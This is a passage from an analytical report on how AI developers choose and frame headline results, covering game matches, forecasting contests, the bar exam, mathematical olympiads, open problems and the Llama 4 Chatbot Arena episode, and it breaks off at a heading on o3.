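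IBM immediately announced that it would apply the technology to medicine. At the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, a project to advise doctors on treatment cost about $62 million and ended without being used for patients. University of Texas auditors reported this in 2016 after examining contracts and spending, and they expressly gave no opinion on whether the system worked. In 2018, Ross and Swetlitz of the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations from another product, Watson for Oncology, which specialists had trained largely on hypothetical patients.

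Some of its results were good. At a hospital in Bangalore, the product's recommendations agreed with those of a panel of cancer doctors in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients do better. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business in 2022.

*Jeopardy!* clues have short, definite answers that are usually somewhere in an encyclopedia. Cancer treatment depends on incomplete records and on evidence that keeps changing, and doctors may disagree about the right answer. IBM also gave the name Watson to several products that shared only part of their software with the quiz-show system. The quiz-show win was therefore very weak evidence about the medical products, even though IBM used its fame to sell them.

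### AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, chose the board game Go because the game has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. Its program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in private, and DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul.

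AlphaGo and Lee Sedol had the same thinking time and played by ordinary rules, so the conditions distorted this result less than most. However, Lee could study only AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui, and it had improved a great deal since then. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0, and DeepMind then retired it from competition.

Unlike IBM, DeepMind later showed that its methods worked on other problems. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, won 100–0 against the version that had played Lee. AlphaZero used the same approach for chess and the Japanese game shogi, and MuZero learned to play without being given the rules. Related methods have since led to faster ways to multiply matrices and contributed to DeepMind's results at mathematical olympiads. Preparing for an event chosen for publicity can therefore produce useful research, especially when the winning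 method contains little knowledge specific to that event.

Even so, such programs could beat champions and still have serious weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to find mistakes in KataGo, a strong public program built on similar methods. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was too weak to beat ordinary amateurs. One of its tricks was to get KataGo to form a large circular group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then capture the group. A strong amateur later learned this trick, which no champion had found in normal play, and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

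### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In complex video games, developers had to settle many more conditions. OpenAI chose Dota 2, a game between two teams of five players, who control characters called heroes, and built OpenAI Five to play it. The system learned by playing against itself for the equivalent of tens of thousands of years. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and OpenAI announced that the system was the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game.

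OpenAI Five's match against OG used 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control extra units. OpenAI Five also received the state of the game as a list of numbers, while the human players read it off a screen. Human-written rules, rather than the trained network, decided which items it bought. The limit on heroes mattered a lot, because choosing heroes and responding to unfamiliar combinations are a large part of professional Dota. OpenAI Five had trained only on this restricted version, whereas OG had spent years preparing for the full game.

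OpenAI disclosed the restrictions and had removed many earlier ones. It also risked losing in public, and its system did lose twice to professional players in August 2018. After OpenAI Five beat OG, the company let anyone play against it for a few days, and the system won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. The 42 defeats show that some teams could find ways to beat it with repeated attempts. OpenAI then retired the system. The company had used the same training software to teach a robot hand to turn a block, and it later used the learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, to train language models to follow instructions.

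DeepMind chose StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army. In matches shown in January 2019, its system AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. All the games used the same map and only one of the game's three races. MaNa and TLO faced a different version of AlphaStar in each game, so they couldn't learn one opponent's habits.

Players mainly objected to AlphaStar's speed and its view of the map. DeepMind pointed out that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than the professionals. But during battles it made short bursts of more than 1,000 a minute, moving individual soldiers with a precision no person can achieve. Human players also make many redundant clicks, so the same number of actions gives them less control. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera. In a live game against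 MaNa, DeepMind used a newer version that had to move a camera, and MaNa won. This is only weak evidence that the camera made the difference, because it was a single game and the newer version had trained for only about a week.

DeepMind responded by giving AlphaStar a camera view and agreeing with TLO on tighter limits on its actions. It entered AlphaStar anonymously in the game's public online league, playing all three races, and in October 2019 reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active players. That was a great achievement, but many viewers of the January games might have expected AlphaStar to beat every professional, and it fell short of that. DeepMind had also widened the task by adding races and maps, so the change in results doesn't measure how much AlphaStar's earlier speed and view had helped. DeepMind didn't go on to challenge the world champion.

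### Language models playing Pokémon and chess

By 2025 developers were showing off general language models in games they weren't specially built to play. Anthropic promoted its Claude models by publicly streaming one of them playing *Pokémon Red*, a slow children's adventure game, and Google's chief executive celebrated when Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the closely related *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025. An independent engineer had built Gemini's harness, which read information directly from the game's memory, maintained a map, and let Gemini call on helper agents to find routes and solve boulder puzzles. Anthropic used a different harness for Claude, so any difference in how far the two models got would have been partly due to the harnesses.

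A forecast from January 2026 shows how to state the conditions beforehand. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes its prediction, made with 80% confidence, that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similar game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. To count, the model had to play without special training for the game and with no more help from the harness than Claude had in the public stream. By August the author thought this had already happened. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and the newer Claude Fable had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours.

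This is much better evidence of progress than a finished game with an unspecified harness. Outsiders still can't confirm that Anthropic did no training on Pokémon, and the internet is full of guides to these games. For a harder prediction, Planned Obsolescence chose *Slay the Spire 2*, a recent card game, because a model would probably have memorised more about the original. That prediction required a generic harness and the skill of a top player after 50 hours of practice. Even with a harness designed for the game, AI agents won 6 of 10 runs at the easiest level but none of 21 two levels higher.

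Public game arenas are meant to give every model the same conditions. Google's competition website Kaggle opened its Game Arena in August 2025 with a three-day chess tournament for eight language models, which had to play without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0 against xAI's Grok 4. The play was far weaker than Deep Blue's, since the aim was to see how well general models reason about a game. Google ran the arena and also had models in it, but used the same software for every entrant. Kaggle treated the knockout tournament as a show and based its permanent ranking on many more games between every pair of models. That was sensible, because a knockout can eliminate a good model after a few unlucky games.

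### Two forecasting results from the same summer

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest anyone can enter and publishes a more controlled comparison. In the contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, entrants give probabilities for several dozen future events, such as election results. AI systems took the first two places in the summer 2026 Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). It was the first Cup an AI had won, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the win in September.

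Mantic, a London company founded by two former AI researchers, won the contest, according to Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), an article written by an AI agent. Mantic's system splits a question into parts, assigns them to several research agents and combines their findings into one probability. The company trained some of its models on forecasting questions and took others from larger developers. Training on forecasting questions is training on the test task, but a contest about future events protects well against training on the answers, because nobody knows them yet.

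According to the Russian headline, Mantic beat 676 "superforecasters", a term for people with an exceptional record of prediction. The article describes them as 676 people, including some professional forecasters. The difference matters because many entrants answer only a few questions. Points add up across questions, so a bot that answers every one can outrank hundreds of people who lost interest. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives an example from the summer 2025 Cup, in which a bot run by Metaculus came 37th of 551, in roughly the top 6%. Only 51 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 37th among those, which put it in the bottom third.

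That doesn't explain first and second place, since the winners also finished ahead of the committed entrants. Luck could explain part of it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places and Mantic was fifth. If those ten had been equally good and chance had decided their final order, bots would have taken both top places 22% of the time (5/10 × 4/9). Two bots at the top is therefore roughly what one might see if the best bots and the best people were equally good. De Neufville, who works with a rival AI forecasting company, Preseen, called such placings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

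Metaculus's own comparison has a stronger design, because Metaculus selects the human opponents for their records and compares the teams on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, despite the words "Pros Beat Bots" in the title. If the teams were equal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

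Bots did less well in the individual rankings, where professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, although bots had won the Cup over the same summer. These results are compatible, because the questions and the people were different and the top of any ranking depends partly on luck. A small real advantage for either side could also go undetected in a tie. Together, the two results support the view that by the summer of 2026 the best bots were about as good as the best people on short-term questions, but not that AI had overtaken people.

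Bots can't win prizes in the Cup, according to Metaculus's guide for bot makers (2026), so companies enter mainly to measure their systems or to be seen winning. Specialised systems like Mantic's also differ from ordinary chatbots, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimated that general models were about six months behind the specialised ones. But more engineering doesn't always help. In the spring comparison, Metaculus gave eleven bots the same language model but different ways of searching for information, and its *FutureEval Spring Results* found that chance could explain the differences in their scores.

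Conditions also matter on ForecastBench, a continuous forecasting test. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced a similar result on it. Some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters see the current market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would therefore have scored well. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI tied to the market will follow it even when it overreacts. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but the market data give its objection some support.

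### Evidence about incentives

IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI all stopped competing after their best-known wins, although further games would have cost little compared with building the systems. They may have valued the event more than a precise measurement of strength, or they may have answered their research question and had good reason to move on. The decision to stop is consistent with either motive, though DeepMind's next programs were more general than AlphaGo, which fits the second.

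Mantic's fundraising is no easier to interpret. The company announced $25 million of investment on 18 September, according to Eclibra, just after news of the Cup result. The win may have helped, but investors normally take weeks or months to agree on a deal, and Mantic was already near the top of the public standings in August. To estimate what the win was worth, we would need to know what the same investors would have paid if Mantic had come fifth.

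The famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because developers can keep quiet about contests they lose. DeepMind played Fan Hui in private and announced the match three months later. If AlphaGo had lost, the public might never have heard about it. Famous victories can show that companies choose favourable events and conditions, but not how often they do so or how many unsuccessful attempts they leave out.

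## Case reports: professional exams, olympiads and open mathematical problems

A company can choose its opponent in a match, but it has less control over an exam that thousands of people take under the same rules. Exam results also give the public an easy comparison, such as "better than 90% of candidates". That comparison depends on who the other candidates are, and in the best-known case they were unusually weak.

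### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In the technical report released with GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI said that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. It combines multiple-choice questions, essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, above the pass mark in every state that used the exam.

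Eric Martínez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). It seemed to come from the results of February exams in Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July. The February candidates include many who failed in July and are trying again, and they score much lower on average. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's position against other groups:

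| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays and writing tasks |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | not given |
| July candidates | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The score is the same in every row. The last two rows are estimates that depend on statistical assumptions, but the comparison with July candidates alone shows that "top 10%" was misleading. The best comparison group depends on the question. For someone deciding whether to consult GPT-4 or a lawyer, the last row is the most relevant, because people who fail the exam don't become lawyers.

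Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but had doubts about the essay scores. The researchers who ran the exam had marked the essays by comparing them with good sample answers, without the exam board's guidelines or trained markers. Some of those researchers worked for Casetext, a company that sold a legal assistant built on GPT-4. Thomson Reuters agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million three months after the announcement, though nobody knows how much the exam result contributed to the price.

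OpenAI said it had done no specific training for the exam, and Martínez's criticism doesn't depend on whether that was true. GPT-4 did pass, which no earlier model had come close to doing, but the comparison with people was mistaken.

### The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, each with three problems, and must write a full proof for each problem. Each proof earns up to seven points, so the maximum score is 42. In July 2025, 630 students competed on Australia's Sunshine Coast, and a gold medal required at least 35 points.

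OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tried an unreleased model on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and both reported a score of 35 points. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, which only six students solved completely. Both companies said their models had kept to the students' time limit and worked in ordinary language, without tools or the internet. They published the proofs, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) judged all ten to be free of logical gaps.

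OpenAI hired former IMO medallists to mark its proofs, and three of them had to agree on each one. Google DeepMind gave its proofs to the IMO's own markers, known as coordinators. Luong and Lockhart (2025) wrote in the company's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, that coordinators had "officially graded and certified" the results, and quoted the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the score.

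One of the markers, the blogger sragavan99 (2025), objected to this kind of wording in *IMO 2025*, calling claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" because asking a couple of individual coordinators isn't the same as going through the full process. The post didn't name a company. Evan Chen (2025) explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that, for the students, the markers agree before the exam how many points each kind of partial progress is worth. This matters most for incomplete proofs, where markers could easily disagree. The score of 35 came from five complete proofs, so the objection casts little doubt on it.

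It is harder to tell how the models reached that score. On the closing day Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether people had helped, and whether the results were reproducible. Terence Tao, a mathematician and former gold medallist, explained that such conditions matter because a team of students would do much better if they had several days for each problem, received hints, or worked together and submitted only their best answer. He added that a team that did badly could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part.

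OpenAI's researchers have said that many copies of the model worked in parallel, but not how many. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) that models often generate several solutions and choose the strongest, and that students would probably score higher too if they could do this. This is a good reason not to rank the models against the students, but a weaker objection to using the score as evidence of what AI can do, because customers can also run many copies of a model.

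### Who asked whom to wait

OpenAI announced its result at about 6 p.m. local time on Saturday 19 July, after the closing ceremony but before the closing party. According to sragavan99, this was within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Google DeepMind announced its own on Monday.

Joseph Myers, who had chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, spoke to the IMO's secretary general at the party and reported the conversation in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, an online discussion started by Jiang (2025). Myers said the markers and the jury generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" to announce AI results so soon, and the markers thought companies should wait at least a week. He made clear that he wasn't speaking for the IMO's board. According to the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin, the companies cooperating with the IMO had agreed on 16 July to announce nothing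 until the 28th.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes both companies' statements. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, that it had done so, and that nobody had asked for a longer delay. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company had respected the board's "original request" to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. He said it announced its results on Monday because the IMO had given permission.

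These accounts don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI wasn't part of the official testing, so it could have missed an agreement among the companies that were. Brown said that the IMO had invited OpenAI two months earlier to a version using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and that OpenAI had declined because it wanted to work in ordinary language. But none of the accounts quotes a written request, so it's unclear how firm the agreement was. OpenAI could also have asked more people before its announcement.

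Its announcement put pressure on the others. According to sragavan99, employees of another AI company took laptops to markers at a dinner after the ceremony and asked them to grade its model's solutions on the spot. Myers had warned in June that companies in a hurry might announce results while the people best placed to comment were still busy at the olympiad. In the same discussion, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had worried about companies marking their own work and keeping quiet about bad results. The markers and the companies apparently didn't agree on public rules in the three weeks they had.

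### Preparation and motive

Google DeepMind openly prepared its model for the olympiad. Luong and Lockhart wrote that the company had given it a collection of high-quality solutions, "some general hints and tips" on IMO problems, and extra training on problem-solving and theorem-proving. Students can't take a collection of solutions into the exam. This preparation was training on the test task, plus some help with elicitation.

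OpenAI stressed that its model was general and not specific to the IMO. Its researchers also described a sprint towards the contest. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Alexander Wei recalled "a mad dash to get there", and his colleague Sheryl Hsu said it had been inspiring "to push specifically for that". The methods may well have been general even if the contest set the deadline. Brown said the company had also collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data, which it planned to use for future models too. The public can't tell how closely this data resembled olympiad problems.

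Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three researchers who led the project, gives unusually direct evidence about why OpenAI wanted the medal. The host recalled the company's 2021 pitch to Sequoia, saying of IMO gold, "It was on the slides, and I remember thinking, 'Oh ..." OpenAI's chief executive was apparently using this milestone to attract investment four years before the company reached it.

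This is one investor's recollection, and it doesn't show how much the slide influenced Sequoia's decision or what motivated the researchers. Hsu and Wei had both competed in mathematics contests, and Wei had long been interested in proofs. Brown said that many colleagues were sceptical of the project, and one put the chance of gold at less than a third. But the interview does show that the company had attached commercial value to this contest well in advance, which outsiders usually have to guess.

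A milestone may also lose its value before anyone reaches it. Patrick Massot, another mathematician in the June discussion, had heard that the team behind AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's earlier olympiad system, didn't want to compete in 2025. The team reportedly said that a gold medal would surprise nobody and anything less would look like failure. Massot added that this might be a bluff. If the report was accurate, the team was considering publicity as well as research.

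### How much the gold medals showed

The medals were less of an advance than they appeared, judging by the difficulty of the problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The five problems that both models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". A typical olympiad has two hard problems, but this one had only one, and it was exceptionally hard.

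Google had reported in May that a version of Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 for difficulty in an American contest. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved an IMO problem rated 40, but people had to translate the problems into Lean for it, and it took up to three days on some. The 2025 IMO had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether the new models had caught up with AlphaProof on hard problems.

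The medal depended on this unusual set of problems. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. In 2025, five solutions were exactly enough for gold. The move from silver to gold changed the headlines much more than it changed what anyone could conclude about the systems' best work.

Epoch AI saw real progress in reliability. The models could submit only one answer to each problem, and they wrote five long proofs without an error, although no program could check such proofs. This progress was arguably more important than the medal, since much useful work is also hard to check.

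Publicly available models did much worse at first. The best of them scored just under 40%, according to *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new contests before the problems can enter their training data. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, then described a harness in which a model repeatedly checked and corrected its own proofs. With this harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems, whereas in MathArena's tests they scored between about 21% and 38%. Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Huang and Yang could work on their method after the problems were public, so their result is weaker evidence of how the same models would have done during the contest. It still suggests that much of the gap came from elicitation rather than secret advances in the models.

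### Perfect scores in 2026

The olympiad in Shanghai in July 2026 had a more formal process for AI. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported that companies received the problems after the students had finished and had a fixed time to send their solutions to the organisers for marking. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, said that the rules prohibited human help. It and the technology company Huawei both announced perfect scores of 42, which only seven of the 666 students achieved.

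Both companies could also claim to be "first" by choosing the category carefully. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) credited Xiaohongshu with the first perfect score, while *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) credited Huawei with the first perfect score by an "AI agent".

Both companies used specialised systems rather than an ordinary model on its own. Huawei entered an agent system optimised for contests, which could use outside tools for algebra and for drawing geometric figures. Xiaohongshu promised to release its model, dots-note-3.0, to the public and did release a preview. DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out that the perfect score came from a different branch of the model, in a special harness that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to improve them. Someone who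 downloads the preview therefore doesn't get the system that won the medal. The official process checked the proofs and set a deadline, but evidently allowed much more specialised preparation than the public might expect.

General models were about as good. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and the news report didn't explain who marked the answers. In a separate test, Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026) reported 42 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a cost of $3.23, 41 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at $17.20, and 30 for DeepSeek V4 Flash at 12 cents. The threshold for gold was 29.

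The 12-cent gold medal deserves some suspicion. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran several attempts and took each model's best score on each problem, but its prices exclude the other attempts. Language models marked the proofs without being told which model had written each one. DeepSeek solved only three problems completely, and nine of its 30 points were for partial progress, which Myers says human markers are reluctant to reward on the hardest problems. With two fewer points, it would have missed gold. Differences in test conditions also explain how Moonshot's Kimi K3 could score 42 in Das's test but only 35 in Cline's.

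GPT-5.6 Sol's result is much more convincing, because Das and others also reported perfect scores for OpenAI's models. The gold threshold was six points lower than in 2025, which suggests that students found the exam harder.

The 2025 result was therefore a good forecast of what customers would soon be able to buy, although specialised preparation had brought the milestone forward by some months. OpenAI had said that it wouldn't release a model with such mathematical ability for several months, and Hsu confirmed that GPT-5, which came out that August, didn't have it. Within a year, anyone could get a better result for a few dollars.

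People also asked whether olympiad medals would lead to original mathematics. Buzzard, who won a gold medal as a student, had said he was "in no position to help" research mathematicians when he arrived at university. Litt (2025), a mathematician at the University of Toronto, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted that AI would match world-class mathematicians within a year. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Even OpenAI's Wei thought the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each, were "still very far away".

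OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems 14 months later, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed with AI's help in November 2026. Schmidt's prediction was roughly right, if a few months early, but the olympiad still wasn't good evidence for it. Litt had argued only that a contest with 90-minute problems couldn't show whether AI was ready for work that takes years, and had added that the remaining obstacles might soon be overcome. This was a reasonable reading of the medal, although people who read far too much into it predicted more accurately.

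### The Erdős problems

An open problem seems harder to prepare for than an exam because nobody has an answer to train on, but someone has to establish that the problem is open. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, said on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

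Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On the website, "open" meant that Bloom personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained solutions. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had only found existing work.

The search was useful, since mathematicians can waste months on a problem that somebody solved decades ago, but it wasn't the achievement Weil had announced. The mistake came from misunderstanding one word on a website, not from manipulating a test or from special training, and asking Bloom before posting would have prevented it. Checking the proofs with software such as Lean wouldn't have helped, because such software can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new.

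The retracted claim about GPT-5 was wrong, but AI did solve some open Erdős problems within months. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) mentions one that both an OpenAI model and Anthropic's Claude Mythos solved.

### Counting the failures

In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main questions had seen no progress for at least ten years. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found the solutions for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company didn't mention how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

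The number of problems OpenAI tried would make a large difference to what the results mean. If it tried only those ten, the model could solve almost any problem of that kind for under $2,000. If it tried 200 at the same price per problem, the success rate was 5% and each solution cost up to $40,000. Even that would be extraordinary for questions that had gone unsolved for a decade, and $40,000 is less than a year's salary for most mathematicians. But a mathematician who needed one particular problem solved would probably get a solution in the first case and not in the second.

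Counting failures as well as successes requires a list of problems fixed in advance. A group of mathematicians made such a list for First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research questions whose answers aren't public. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that in the second round at least one AI answered six or seven of the ten questions essentially correctly. The systems also produced a great deal of worthless material that experts had to read. Only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to that round's stricter rules, so its results provide no evidence about companies that stayed away. In the first round, in February, companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models, but the companies revealed little about how those efforts worked.

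### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026, five days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (how thick it is) and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether the speed can become infinite in a finite time, which they call blow-up.

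The official problem can be solved either by proving that flows without an outside force always stay smooth, or by giving an example of a smooth starting flow and a smooth force for which the equations break down. OpenAI's proof does the second. A computer has checked it, so there is no serious doubt that it is correct. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent.

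The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes OpenAI's account of where the method came from. He had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

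A computer check can't settle this disagreement, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. A denial of having seen the work wouldn't fully settle it either, because just learning that capable people are making progress with a certain method can save researchers years of trying others. But two groups often reach the same idea independently, especially on a famous problem with few promising approaches. Both sides also have an interest in the outcome, since Alpöge works for OpenAI's main rival.

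The dispute affects what the proof shows about AI, as well as who gets credit. If the agents chose the method themselves, they did the whole job of a research mathematician on one of the hardest problems in the field. If people pointed them to a working method, the agents still carried out an enormous and difficult argument, but they did not make one of the most important decisions. The theorem is the same in both cases, and readers cannot learn from it what those 88 hours cost or whether similar runs failed on other famous problems.

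On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that blow-up can happen without an outside force. Terence Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), along with a similar proof, written with Matei Coiculescu, for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Both proofs relied heavily on AI and have versions that a computer can check. The Navier–Stokes result is stronger than OpenAI's, because the official problem allows the force to be zero, so an unforced example also answers it. The proof makes Buckmaster's claim that he was working on a serious method more credible, but it came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement and can't show what OpenAI knew beforehand. Dated drafts, messages and prompts from before 8 September would be much better evidence.

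## Case reports: named benchmarks

A benchmark score is easier to check than a disputed proof because other people can run the same test once a company releases its model. When they retested Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3, the models scored far below the announced results. In both cases, the company had announced a score for a version that customers never received.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena

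Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open model on 5 April 2025. The launch post, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 points and placed second on Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena. The main text of the post didn't explain that this version was a different model from the one people could download.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick seemed much worse on other platforms, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, which showed it giving long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena also added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it was 32nd on 12 April.

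In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It added that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The arena's style control setting adjusts the ranking for the length and formatting of answers. With it on, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. Length and formatting therefore probably don't explain most of the drop to 32nd, unless the adjustment misses much of what voters like about a model's style, such as a friendly tone. The rankings also make the difference look larger than it was. Many scores were close together, and some older models ranked above Anthropic's popular Claude Sonnet 3.7.

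All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance* reports that a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The spokesperson described this one as a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LM Arena". The word "also" suggests that the high rank was a by-product, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 private variants Meta tested on the arena before the launch.

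Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said a separate accusation, that the company had trained on test sets, was "simply not true". He blamed the models' uneven quality on services that hadn't yet set them up properly. Set-up did affect some scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis raised its overall score for Scout, Maverick's smaller sibling, from 36 to 43 after it began accepting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". But Maverick's score rose by only one point, and set-up problems can't explain the arena result, because Meta and LMArena agree that the high-ranking version was a special one.

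LeCun made his later remark about fudged results in a Financial Times interview as he was leaving Meta. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. LeCun had fallen out with the company over its direction, and has said he had almost nothing to do with its language models after the first Llama. His account of how the team produced the scores is therefore probably second-hand, though it fits what LMArena found.

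Meta may not have broken any explicit rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the arena didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. That summer, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the ranking to publicly available models but didn't spell out that the tested and released versions had to match. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants an early score to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. Companies may still test several variants in private and release the one that voters like best, but customers then get the model that earned the score.

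Even if Maverick had earned second place honestly, the ranking would have been poor evidence of how well it did other kinds of work. Fiction.live, a storytelling site, tests how well models understand long stories. With 120,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), Maverick scored 28.1% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

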